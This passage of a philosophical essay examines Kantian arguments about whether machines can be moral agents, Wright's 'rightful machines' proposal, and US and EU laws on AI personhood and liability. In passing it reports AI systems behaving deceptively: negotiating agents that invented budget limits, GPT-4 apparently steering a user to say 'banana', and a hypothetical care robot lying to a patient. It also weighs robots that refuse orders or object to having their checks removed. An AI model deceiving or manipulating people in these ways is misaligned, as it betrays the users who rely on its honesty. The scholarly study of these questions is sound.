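That standard would be hard for humans to meet, because they get most of their principles from parents and teachers. Benossi and Bernecker therefore need the weaker standard, which they take from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek. It requires an autonomous agent to be the source of the moral law's authority over her, but not the author of the law itself. For example, a girl may learn from her grandmother not to read other people's letters. The rule has become her own when she would follow it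 even if her grandmother changed her mind about it.

A robot could fail this test even if it checked every maxim by Kant's standard. Manna and Nath compare AI systems to Kant's calculating shopkeeper, which isn't quite fair to a robot that rejects every impermissible maxim however much it would gain. But a programmer could delete the check, and if the robot then lied as readily as it had told the truth, its honesty would have been precarious too, for a different reason. A robot that acted from duty would at least object to the deletion, though it could do so without trying to prevent it, as a clerk may protest against an order and then resign.

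Nobody knows how to build a robot whose objection would be sincere, and Benossi and Bernecker say much the same about Kant's conditions in general. But this shows only that we can't build such robots yet. They write that robots "seem unable" to make the moral law valid for themselves, then draw the much stronger conclusion that it is "impossible" to consider them rational agents.

### Objections to the machines we have

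Schönecker puts more weight on feelings than on freedom. He thinks feelings are essential to morality, despite Kant's reputation for keeping them out of it. We work out what we ought to do by reasoning, for instance by testing whether a maxim can be universalised. A feeling, which Kant called respect, lets us recognise that the result binds us. Someone without that feeling could learn that her maxim fails the test, as she might learn that a sentence breaks a rule of Latin grammar, and not see why this should stop her.

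Kant later listed four such feelings: pleasure or displeasure at whether our conduct agrees with the law, conscience, love of other people, and self-respect. He thought there could be no duty to have them, since a being without them couldn't make sense of duty.

Schönecker then has to show that computers feel nothing. He uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like, so the physical facts had left something out. But Schönecker thinks that we can know everything about a computer by knowing what it is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

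Mary's story doesn't support that last step. If a full physical description of a brain leaves out what red looks like, a full description of a computer could also leave out what the computer feels, if anything. So we can't tell from the description alone whether the computer has feelings.

Schönecker concedes that if minds developed out of matter in animals, they could develop in computers too. He thinks this very unlikely, because a single living cell is extremely complex, whereas a computer is so primitive that we have no more reason to attribute a mind to it than to a sewing machine. This argument is about the machines we have now, but he also argues that even a future computer with feelings couldn't feel respect, because respect has its source in reason and reason isn't part of nature. Like the objection from freedom, this second argument depends on granting humans a noumenal side and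 denying it to machines.

The holy will is a problem here too, because it wills the good but has no inclinations to overcome and so doesn't need the feeling of respect. Moral feeling therefore can't be a condition of every kind of moral agency. Schönecker answers that a holy being has a will, whereas a computer has none because its states aren't about anything, though he acknowledges that philosophers dispute this.

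Chakraborty and Bhuyan see an AI system's main deficiency as its lack of temptations. They describe a Kantian agent as someone who has felt the pull of her inclinations, reasoned against them and chosen the moral law. In their view, a system that can't go through this struggle has no will in Kant's sense. Powers drew the opposite conclusion, that a machine would make a good Kantian because it would have no weakness of will and no need for regret.

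If a holy will is possible, Powers has the stronger argument. If an agent needs inner conflict, engineers may already be building a primitive form of it into machines. Benossi and Bernecker mention self-driving cars, in which a rule to protect human life can conflict with a lower-level rule to optimise comfort. A preference for smooth braking isn't a temptation, but a more capable robot could have competing aims that were harder to set aside.

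Brożek and Janik (2019), in *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?*, go further than Powers in observing that no human being can ever be the agent Kant describes, and that a machine could more easily come close. Yet they deny that present machines are moral agents, because emotions don't drive a machine's behaviour and so it can't take full part in the moral life of a community, which depends on culture and intuition as well as rules. For example, a robot colleague might keep every promise but not notice that someone was waiting for an apology. They expect people to become more likely to recognise machines as moral agents as the machines become more like humans. If so, a robot could gain acceptance by acquiring moods and loyalties that take it further from Kant's ideal.

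Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), reaches the same verdict on present systems for reasons that have little to do with feeling. Semler argues that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, but it would have to act intentionally and both understand and respond to moral reasons. Semler examines language models and systems trained by trial and error, and concludes that they have no mental states and so do not act intentionally. Ward and colleagues' tests suggest otherwise, at least for GPT-4, which seemed to aim at getting a user to say "banana". Systems released since Semler finished the thesis in January 2025 would need a new assessment.

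Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for what they do. The six-year-old who breaks a window out of spite might act wrongly without being responsible for it, and so might a future robot.

Semler thinks people shouldn't hand moral decisions to machines, however reliable, until there are such robots, because what should have been a moral action then becomes mere behaviour. This argument is persuasive for a letter of condolence, but less so for a brake that stops a car sooner than the driver could.

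### Acting on coherent reasons

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) try to define autonomy so that a machine needs neither feelings nor an exemption from physics to have it. They distinguish action from mere behaviour. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, since nobody supposes that the mosquito weighed its options. The same is true of a hiccup. But if a man holds his breath because his hiccups annoy him and he has heard that this stops them, we can explain what he does both by events in his nervous system and by those reasons. Hooker and Kim call behaviour autonomous action if it can have both kinds of explanation. A robot's behaviour could qualify even if its circuits determined every movement.

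They then argue as follows:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

Step 3 relies on a version of Kant's universal law test. If a woman thinks certain reasons justify her action, she must accept that they would justify it for anyone else who had them. If she lies just because deceiving people is convenient, she fails the test in the same way as Kant's borrower. Hooker and Kim contrast her with the office workers in Amsterdam who told the police they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and the lie would have served that purpose even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

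The test is only useful if the machine applies it to its real reason for acting. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance with instructions to use its siren for non-urgent patients on certain routes between nine and ten in the morning. Each instruction is so narrow that everyone could follow it without other drivers starting to ignore sirens. But the general plan behind the instructions, to use the siren whenever it saves time, fails the test.

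In their view, a neural network's output is only a cause of what the robot does, not a reason for it. The network would have to supply reasons along with its choices. Today's language models readily do this, but they may make up the reasons afterwards.

If Hooker and Kim are right, Tonkens's premise 1 is false, and machine ethicists who want a robot that does no wrong should want a fully autonomous one. But step 4 is hard to believe about people. A swindler who talks a pensioner out of her savings has reasons that explain his behaviour well, since he wanted money and she trusted him. If his fraud wasn't an autonomous action, it is unclear why anyone may blame him for it. Hooker and Kim could reply that he is an agent because he can act autonomously, and that he failed to use this capacity. But a robot could also have the capacity and fail to use it, so making a robot autonomous wouldn't ensure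 that it was ethical.

Hooker and Kim's theory also revives Tonkens's worry about using such a machine. The theory includes a duty not to interfere with another agent's ethical plans without informed consent. The duty is based on the nature of agency and applies whether or not the agent is human, so it would protect an autonomous robot from its owner. An owner who wiped the robot's memory halfway through a task would need a justification. Hooker and Kim say that nothing in their essay implies that anyone should build such machines.

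### Does its design give the machine an excuse?

An agent whose reasons are coherent may still have an excuse if someone else implanted them. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, applies this idea to machines. Courtenage argues that a morally responsible agent must control its action, intend it and know what harm it will do. The agent needn't be conscious, since people blame and boycott companies, which feel nothing. A machine seems at first to meet these conditions as well as a company does. It ranks its options and stores information about the world and its goals, and its programmers can give it a definition of harm or examples to learn from.

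Courtenage's doubts are about control. Suppose Xavier wants Zoe to suffer and secretly limits Yusuf to actions that hurt her. If Yusuf wants to hurt her anyway, and decides to ruin her reputation rather than empty her bank account, he can still be to blame. Suppose instead that Xavier plants beliefs and desires in Yusuf's mind, so that hurting Zoe is all he can think of doing. Yusuf does what he wants, and nobody forces him, but he isn't to blame because Xavier put the desire there. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control.

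Courtenage thinks designers exercise this kind of control over a machine, because they fix what it seeks and how it chooses to ensure that it achieves their goal. Founders design companies too, but a company's human members bring their own free choices to its decisions.

This argument also rules out one possible answer to Tonkens. If a company gave its nursing robot a passion for nursing so that it always agreed to work, the robot's agreement would only reflect what the company wanted. The company couldn't cite that agreement to show that it wasn't using the robot merely as a means.

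Human upbringing is a test for the argument. Nobody chooses her genes or her parents, and parents work hard to influence what their children want. If that were enough for an excuse, everyone would have one. Parents have much less control than engineers, but the degree of control doesn't seem to decide the matter. Suppose parents set out to raise a ruthless banker and succeed completely. When he cheats a client at the age of forty, their success doesn't excuse him, because he has had twenty years to see what his conduct does to people and reconsider. An eight-year-old whose parents have taught him to pick pockets hasn't had that chance, and we blame him much less. Yusuf can't reconsider at all, because Xavier has made any alternative inconceivable to him.

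Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ and asks whether it would matter for TJ's moral agency if biological parents had produced it, somebody had designed it in a laboratory, or a magician had conjured it up. The banker's case suggests that an agent's origin matters less than whether it can examine the aims it started with and give them up if they are wrong.

Courtenage concedes that designers might specify a future machine so abstractly that their influence would be too weak to excuse it. This seems to be a different test, based on the strength of the designers' influence, and it works only if someone can say how weak that influence must be. Language models may not qualify, even though nobody writes their answers in advance. Developers train them at length towards particular kinds of behaviour, so the influence can be strong even when the code is general.

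Even if designers have only weak influence over an agent's aims, that isn't enough to make the agent responsible. On Courtenage's view, Gervais and Nay's negotiating agents, which invented budget limits without being told to, have less of an excuse than agents told to lie. But this doesn't show that they could have questioned the habit, because an accident of training can fix an agent's aims as firmly as a designer can.

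Giving an agent the means to question its aims doesn't seem like manipulation. Hooker and Kim describe a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends this as his autonomous choice. If a teacher gets him to see that the answer is 4, she has deliberately changed his belief, but he can check the new one by counting oranges. An engineer could give a robot a working test for maxims and let it apply the test to her instructions. She would then be more like the teacher than like Xavier.

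Her robot might decide that its work was wrong and stop, so its makers could no longer be sure it would do what they built it for. The conflict Tonkens describes therefore doesn't depend on Kant's view of freedom. The more firmly makers fix what a robot will do, the weaker its claim to have chosen its actions. But they may not have to give up much control. A hospital could accept a nursing robot that refused only wrong orders, since it hopes its human nurses would do the same.

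## Law without motives: Wright's rightful machine

A hospital that wants its nursing robot to refuse wrong orders has to tell the engineers which orders are wrong, and its nurses may not agree. Ava Thomas Wright, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, proposes a standard that doesn't require settling every such disagreement or giving the robot a good will. In *Rightful Machines* (2022), she argues that a machine should first of all respect people's rights as public law defines them. She takes the idea from Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which treats right and virtue separately.

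### Duties that other people may enforce

A duty of right is one that other people may compel a person to fulfil. If a man owes his plumber money, a court can order his bank to pay, and the debt is settled even if he resents paying. A duty of virtue is a duty to have a certain end. Kant names two such ends in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He explains in *General Divisions of the Metaphysic of Morals* that no outside lawmaker can make anyone adopt an end. If a government made the man attend a weekly class on generosity, he might still not adopt the happiness of others as his end.

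Kant calls the corresponding qualities of actions "legality" and "morality". According to his *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, an action has legality if it agrees with the law, whatever the motive, and morality if duty is also the motive. The calculating shopkeeper's fair prices have only legality. One duty can involve both qualities. For example, keeping a contract is a duty of right, but Kant adds that someone who keeps it when nobody could force him to also shows virtue.

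An action is right, in Kant's sense, if it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, where freedom means not being constrained by another person's choice. The surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient therefore acts wrongly, because she imposes her choice on his body. It makes no difference that she means well or that he will live longer. Neither Olson's logic nor Lindner and Bentzen's program could handle this case. The passenger who pays her taxi driver does him no wrong, even if she doesn't care whether he earns anything.

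Kant justifies compulsion, despite its apparent conflict with freedom, as a way of removing an obstacle to freedom. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier draft of Wright's paper, applies this to self-defence. A woman who pushes an attacker away constrains him only by preventing him from constraining her.

### Wright's proposal

Wright starts with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people judged online whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Most would have the car kill one person to avoid killing five. They also preferred to spare the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the overweight, and people of high status over people of low status. Wright objects that a car with these preferences would not treat people as equals, because an executive and a cleaner on the same crossing have the same right not to be run over.

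Better preferences wouldn't remove the whole problem. Kant thought that even people who all meant well would disagree about their rights, because reason alone can't settle every detail and nobody has a natural authority to settle it for the others. So they need shared laws and courts. Once a legitimate public authority decides a disputed right, its decision takes priority over anyone's private moral opinion, including an engineer's. Wright calls this the priority of right.

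She thinks this standard would make an engineer's work easier, because it is easier to say what Minnesota's statute on helping at the scene of an accident requires than what the virtue of helping others requires in a particular situation. She is right about the contrast, but many legal duties are vaguer than she suggests. For example, a car with a duty to drive with reasonable care would still have to work out what is reasonable on an icy road.

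Duties of right also avoid much of Tonkens's challenge. If a machine isn't free, it can't be virtuous, but its conduct can still agree with the law. If it is free, forcing it to be virtuous would violate its freedom. Wright suggests that a control system that held it to its duties of right might not, because others are entitled to enforce those duties anyway. On this view, the hospital could stop a free robot from hitting patients but couldn't make it work nights.

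Wright expects rightful machines to avoid paternalistic meddling too. But the law forbids only some lies, such as fraud, so a care robot could probably get Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it was going to the junkyard. In a place without a legal duty to rescue, a rightful robot could also roll past a drowning child. Wright claims only that a moral machine must first be a rightful one, so a designer could add duties of honesty and rescue, as long as the robot never violated anyone's rights to fulfil them.

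Lawful authorities have done terrible things, and a robot that deferred to the legislatures of the American South would have returned people to slavery. Wright excludes slavery by limiting the priority of right to legitimate systems, which respect freedom and equality and whose laws everyone could consent to. But someone has to judge which laws are legitimate, and if the robot does it, it will need much of the moral judgment that Wright hoped it could do without.

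Motives also remain a practical problem. Kant expected legal systems to rely on motives other than duty, especially aversion. The fine, for example, deters most people who would like to park on a double yellow line. Fines don't deter a robot, so its designer has to find another way to keep its conduct lawful. If she tells it to minimise its maker's legal costs, it will have the same reason as the calculating shopkeeper to cheat whenever nobody is likely to sue.

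### The large man and the driver

Wright tests her proposal on two versions of the trolley problem. In *Footbridge*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. About 90 per cent of people say they wouldn't push him. In *Driver*, the trolley's driver can stay on the main track and kill five people or turn onto a side track and kill one. About 90 per cent say they would turn. The philosopher Philippa Foot explained the difference by saying that duties not to kill are more important than duties to help. Wright thinks Foot was roughly correct but needed to explain why.

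In *Footbridge*, the large man's right to life includes a right to demand that nobody kill him to help others. Wright thinks any legal system that everyone could accept would have to include this right. The five have no right to demand that a stranger kill him to save them. The stranger has at most an ethical duty to help them, and the large man's right overrides it. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* adds that even if the large man had an ethical duty to jump, nobody could make him act ethically by pushing him. So there is no conflict between duties of right.

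In *Driver*, both the person on the side track and the five can make the same demand as the large man. Wright argues that whoever drives a vehicle already has a legal duty to drive it safely, so a driver who stays on course violates a duty rather than merely failing to help the five. Similarly, a motorist would violate this duty if she drove into five people stranded in her lane when she could safely change lanes.

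Some Kantians disagree. *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent* (Fedotova, 2023) reports E. E. Schmidt's view that a trolley driver who stays on course isn't responsible for a killing, because the trolley was already going that way, whereas turning it would be an unjustifiable killing. Schmidt concludes that programmers shouldn't specify whom a car should hit. Wright has the better argument about self-driving cars, because a car's program steers constantly, so staying in lane is as much its output as swerving.

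Wright leaves out the version with a bystander at a lever, which Lindner and Bentzen used. She thinks people's answers to it depend on whether they see the bystander as having a driver's control.

In *Driver*, there are duties of right on both sides, so the priority of right can't decide between them. Wright first suggests that the driver should violate as few rights as possible, which explains why most people would turn. She then questions this, because the one person on the side track can complain that a benefit to others doesn't justify violating his rights. If the law gives no reason to prefer either side, she argues, nobody may rightfully enforce either duty, because no one could consent to a system that would punish them whatever they did.

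A legislature or court therefore has to settle the matter. Wright thinks that more than one answer could be legitimate and that different places could choose differently, as American states do over whether people partly to blame for their own injuries can claim compensation. So the conflict in *Driver* lasts until a public authority resolves it, unlike the one in *Footbridge*, which disappears on closer inspection. A human driver can't wait for a ruling, but a car manufacturer could ask for one before selling the car.

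*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* gives an example of how the answer might vary. Five people are illegally crossing a motorway, and a self-driving car can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. Where manufacturers must pay compensation regardless of fault, the draft predicts that they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs them less than five. Where the five people's own fault rules out compensation, it predicts that the car will drive on and kill them. This prediction is plausible, but a rule that denies people compensation doesn't give anyone permission to kill them. The published paper keeps the comparison between states but leaves out the car example.

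### When the law contradicts itself

For Kant, a collision of duties is inconceivable, because two opposite actions can't both be necessary. Two *grounds* of duty may compete, but only the stronger can produce an actual duty. Wright treats this as a requirement on lawmakers, since real laws do sometimes conflict. In her example, a town requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and then an agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base.

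If OB means "it is obligatory that" and *a* is the action of stopping, the driver is subject to both OB *a* and OB ¬*a*. Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, has the theorem

¬(OB *a* ∧ OB ¬*a*)

so a machine that reasoned with it couldn't consistently represent her situation. Some other logics tolerate the contradiction, but they give nobody a reason to remove it.

Wright considers two alternatives. A non-monotonic logic can choose between sets of obligations that are each consistent. A logic of belief revision changes the rules themselves, for example to "stop at stop signs, except in front of military bases". Wright leans towards the second because it makes every change to the law explicit. But a car has no authority to amend traffic laws, so it would still need a fallback at this stop sign until the town acted.

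### Persons, things and imputation

So far, Wright's standard concerns what a machine does. Kant explains separately who is responsible for an action. To impute an action to someone is to judge that he freely caused it, and when a court makes this judgment, it also attaches legal consequences to the action. Kant defines a person as a subject to whom actions can be imputed and a thing as something to which they can't. A thing has no freedom, though people may freely use it.

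The agent's state of mind matters here, even though his motive didn't affect whether he kept the law. Kant distinguishes a fault (*culpa*), an unintentional breach that is still imputable, from a crime (*dolus*), which the agent commits knowing that it is a breach. The earlier draft of Wright's paper describes duties of right as independent of the agent's "intent", which she changed to "motive" in the published version. The change is an improvement, because whether a diner is a thief may depend on whether she knew that the umbrella was someone else's, but not on whether she wanted it for herself or for her sister.

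A rightful machine fits awkwardly into Kant's scheme of legal relations. Kant lists four kinds of being with which humans might have such relations: those with neither rights nor duties, those with both, those with duties only, and those with rights only. He finds real legal relations only with the second kind, human beings. Beings with duties but no rights would be slaves, people without legal personality, and he leaves that category empty.

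A robot with legal duties and no rights would seem to belong in the empty place. But if it is a thing, it has no duties. "The robot has a duty not to push the large man" must then be shorthand for a duty that its makers and users owe him. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* similarly says that a machine that isn't a person couldn't plead self-defence, because it has no right of its own to protect. A human night watchman, by contrast, may injure an attacker to save his own life.

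Kant's definitions imply that a machine can act in accordance with the law without being responsible when it fails to. Suppose a supermarket's delivery robot keeps to the pavement and the speed limit for a year and then runs over a pensioner's foot. Its good record doesn't make the injury imputable to it, just as a clock that has kept good time for a year isn't to blame when it stops. A man who speeds every morning, by contrast, conforms poorly to the law but is responsible each time.

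The Max Planck Institute's *Three Criminal Responsibility Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence Agency* objects that AI agents fall somewhere between persons and things. The project asks whether they could be deterred, or morally educated as children are. A Kantian could accept that either might be possible and still refuse to impute anything to them, since a dog can learn to stay off the sofa without becoming a person. Moral education is a harder case for the Kantian, because a child who learns from it is becoming someone who can answer for what she does.

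### Whose will does the machine carry?

Even "legality" may be too strong a word for what a machine achieves. As Fedotova acknowledges, a merely legal action in Kant's theory still requires a will, moved by a feeling such as fear. A driver who slows down because she has seen a speed camera has such a will. An AI system has no will, so strictly speaking its actions have neither legality nor morality.

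Fedotova nevertheless concludes that AI can act legally, because it carries a human "quasi-will". Like Benossi and Bernecker, she applies Kant's remark about automata to AI, since people set its goals and correct its errors. She therefore argues that developers should make AI follow laws that protect freedom and rights, without choosing a moral principle for it, and that developers are morally responsible for what it does.

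This works well when a machine does what somebody wanted. If a thief programs a drone to take parcels from doorsteps, the thief is guilty of the thefts and the drone is only his tool.

The quasi-will works less well when nobody wanted what happened. Gervais and Nay's negotiating agents, for example, invented budget limits without being told to. Fedotova treats unexpected behaviour as an error that the programmer failed to foresee or correct. That may be a good reason to hold him responsible, but it rests on his own carelessness, which Kant would call *culpa*. The machine wasn't carrying out his will when it did something he hadn't thought of. So the quasi-will adds nothing in the disputed cases, although it explains responsibility for the drone, where responsibility is hardly in doubt.

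It also doesn't specify whose will to look for. One company may have trained the delivery robot's steering software and another built its brakes, while the supermarket set its top speed and a customer asked it to hurry. Fedotova holds the developer responsible, but the supermarket may have had the best chance of preventing the accident. Nida-Rümelin agrees in *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility* that machines can't bear responsibility, but points out that it may be impossible to determine which person involved made a mistake.

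Perhaps everyone took all the care they owed the pensioner, in which case nobody acted wrongfully. Kant says that the bad consequences of a wrongful action may be imputed to the agent, but those of doing one's duty may not, so under his rule her injury could not be imputed to anyone. A legislature could still make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, as in the draft's motorway example. The manufacturer would then owe her money despite having done nothing wrong, and the robot that ran over her foot would owe her nothing.

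## Should the law make robots persons? The European proposal and the Ohio bill

The pensioner whose foot the delivery robot ran over has no claim against the robot, and the robot would have no money to pay her if she did. A legislature could let people sue the robot in its own name and require somebody to set money aside for it, much as earlier legislatures did for companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of this idea. Since 2022 several American states have considered laws to rule it out, and at least two have passed them.

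### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics dealt partly with how to compensate people whom robots injure. In paragraph 59, the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several options. These included compulsory insurance like that for cars, compensation funds, and limited liability for makers and owners who paid into such a fund. Option (f) was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

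The Parliament asked the Commission only to consider making robots electronic persons, and the same resolution placed responsibility on humans for the time being. Under option (f), a robot would qualify by being sophisticated and autonomous, even if it lacked the good intentions of a Kantian robot or had no intentions at all.

Electronic personhood is meant to fill a gap in the law. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) illustrates the gap with an example from German contract law. Suppose a supplier's software agent breaks a contract with a bakery. The program can't be liable, because it lacks the legal capacity to act. If the supplier can show that it violated no obligation itself, the bakery bears the loss. If the agent were an electronic person, the bakery could sue it.

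More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed option (f) in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal status would suit robots. A robot treated like a human being would have human rights, such as a right to dignity, while one treated like a company would need people to represent and direct it.

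The worry about human rights is weak, because legislatures can grant some rights and withhold others. A company, for example, can own a warehouse but can't vote. A better objection is that an electronic person would need people to act for it. Somebody would have to open its post, hire its lawyer and decide whether to settle a claim. If the owner did all this, a victim might wonder why she couldn't sue the owner instead.

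Bertolini and Episcopo write in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* that the idea "didn't gain momentum" and did not appear in later European initiatives. In their reading, the Parliament's own proposal of October 2020 seems to exclude legal status for robots altogether.

### Idaho and Utah

Idaho was the first American state to legislate against legal personhood for robots, though robots weren't its only concern. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, reports that Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels with robot sex workers. The article names her House Bill 647 as the one that became law, but LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022) shows that the governor signed House Bill 720 on 31 March 2022.

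Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) prohibits granting personhood in the state to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects. The legislators added a sentence to protect the status of existing companies, which might otherwise count as inanimate objects.

Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), which forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and other listed things, including land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Utah Code (2026) defines governmental entities to include the courts and the Legislature, although a later Legislature could presumably repeal the ban. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

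Neither ban settles who has to pay when a robot hurts someone. The pensioner would learn from them only whom she can't sue.

### Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio bill also assigns liability. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in September 2025, and he was mocked on *The Late Show* for its clause against marrying chatbots. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) explains that the bill is in effect an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. In WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), Claggett says its purpose is to stop AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions.

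Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, AI systems would be nonsentient for all legal purposes. An AI system could not be a person, a spouse, a company director or the owner of property. Liability would fall as follows:

| Party | Definition | When liable |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or user | An owner is anyone who creates, controls, deploys, operates or has authority over the system | For any direct or indirect harm the system causes, even through misuse, if the owner or user "directed or employed" it |
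| Developer or manufacturer | A developer designs, codes and first creates the system; a manufacturer produces or supplies it | If a defect in design, construction or instructions causes the harm, but not for someone else's misuse without proof of negligence or a design defect |
| Parent company or other controlling entity | Not defined | If the claimant shows that it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary, used a corporate structure to hide liability, or controlled the decisions while sheltering behind layers of companies |
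| AI system | Software or a machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions | Never; any attempt to hold it liable is void |

Anyone who creates a system counts as its owner, so every developer is also an owner. A court could therefore use the rule for owners to hold a developer responsible for a customer's misuse, even though the rule for developers protects against this. The phrase "directed or employed" may prevent that result if judges apply it to owners as well as users.

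It is also unclear whether an owner has to be at fault to be liable. The rule for owners doesn't mention fault, but another section requires owners to supervise their systems and states that failing to do so "may constitute negligence", which would hardly matter if they had to pay in any case. Suppose the supermarket inspected its delivery robot every morning and couldn't have foreseen the accident. Read literally, the rule would still require the supermarket to compensate the pensioner, but a judge who wanted the section on negligence to have some effect might find it not liable.

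The Ohio bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but the term appears nowhere else in the bill, as Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official analysis for legislators. The drafters seem to have considered this behaviour and then forgotten to write a rule for it. The negotiating agents that invented budget limits without instructions would be an obvious case for such a rule.

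Under one section of the Ohio bill, labelling a system "aligned," "ethically trained" or "value locked" would not, on its own, reduce the liability of its owner or developer. This is sensible, since anyone can apply such a label. But an owner who could prove that her Kantian robot tested every maxim and refused to act on those that failed could offer the proof as evidence of the "adequate safety features" that the bill requires. It might persuade a court that she hadn't been negligent, though the robot itself still couldn't owe the victim anything.

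The declaration that AI systems are nonsentient is odder. A legislature can decide whether a robot may own a house, but passing a law can't determine whether the robot feels anything. The clause may mean only that Ohio's courts must proceed as if robots felt nothing, but the rest of the bill doesn't need even that. The law can hold a farmer liable for damage his bull does without denying that the bull has feelings.

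The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1746* repeats most of the Ohio text nearly word for word. It differs mainly on parent companies. Both bills have a section on "piercing the corporate veil", which means making those behind a company pay what the company owes. The Missouri bill lets courts do this in the three situations in the table, whereas under the Ohio bill parent companies owe nothing unless the claimant proves an exception.

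Claggett's bill had three committee hearings in the autumn of 2025. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* shows the Alliance for Secure AI in favour and TechNet, a technology industry group, against. The bill has made little progress since. In November 2026, Claggett, who chairs the committee, said that none of the eight AI bills before it was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. The legislature had until mid-December to pass any of them.

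### Would a robot person let its owner off?

Lawmakers in other states also want to stop companies from blaming their machines. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that because it isn't a person, companies can't shift responsibility for accidents onto it. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody may use it to avoid criminal liability.

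Maynard's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. A company can blame a thing as easily as a person. If a lorry skids into a shop, the haulier may blame the ice, and if the driver took proper care, the shopkeeper may get nothing. Making something a person also doesn't release everyone else from liability. The courier who knocked down a cyclist is a person, but his employer still has to pay for the injury.

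Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The rule applies whether or not the law treats the system as a person.

Waltermann draws a similar conclusion in general terms. She thinks holding an AI responsible would not by itself let companies escape responsibility, because a legislature can hold both responsible. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are less confident. Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, quote their warning that people who sued an electronic person would face the problems that earlier kinds of legal person have caused. For example, an investor can bring a claim against the other party under an investment treaty but can't be held to account under it.

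Waltermann is right about the options open to a legislature, but the European resolution shows why Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were worried about which one it would choose. If a legislature created electronic persons and also adopted the Parliament's option of limited liability, the owner might never lose more than her payment to the fund.

### Real intentions and ascribed ones

These bills also raise the question of whether the law may hold something responsible if it has no mind. Brożek and Jakubiec describe two extreme answers. Restrictivists think that responsibility requires intention, free will or consciousness, and that no machine has them. Permissivists think the law is a flexible tool, so a legislature can make anything responsible, even a river or a comet.

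The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whose argument Brożek and Jakubiec summarise, accuses restrictivists of a "realist mistake". He thinks we ascribe intention and free will to each other rather than discover them. If a colleague takes the last biscuit, we assume she meant to, without examining her brain. On this view, nothing prevents us from ascribing intentions to machines too. But Hage thinks we should hold a machine responsible only if doing so has good effects, such as improving its later behaviour or somebody else's.

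Intentions can be real even though we ascribe them without testing for them. We assume that a sneezing colleague has a cold without testing for it either. And we can be wrong about intentions, as when a jury convicts a woman of stealing an umbrella that she mistook for her own. If her intention were only what others ascribed to her, it would be hard to say what the jury got wrong.

Waltermann supports Hage with evidence that human agency is less real than it seems. In a 2005 study, people compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants rated the man as better qualified whichever description he had, but they thought they were judging by how important education or being streetwise was for the job. In another experiment, people believed they had freely chosen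 which finger to move, although magnetic stimulation of the brain had caused the movement.

These experiments show that people are often wrong about why they act, but not that they never act on their intentions. A man who books a dental appointment, takes the afternoon off and turns up on time has carried out an intention, even if he is wrong about why he chose that dentist. So Waltermann's evidence doesn't establish that "there is no such thing as 'real' agency".

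Waltermann's legal argument doesn't need so strong a claim. Medieval courts tried animals, and until 1957 married women in the Netherlands couldn't perform legal acts without their husbands' consent. These women could obviously form intentions, but the law denied them legal capacity anyway. So a legislature can grant legal capacity to things that lack real agency, or deny it to people who have real agency. The Dutch example also shows that such a decision can be unjust, and Waltermann accepts that whether to make an AI responsible needs a separate argument.

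### Would anybody take such a law seriously?

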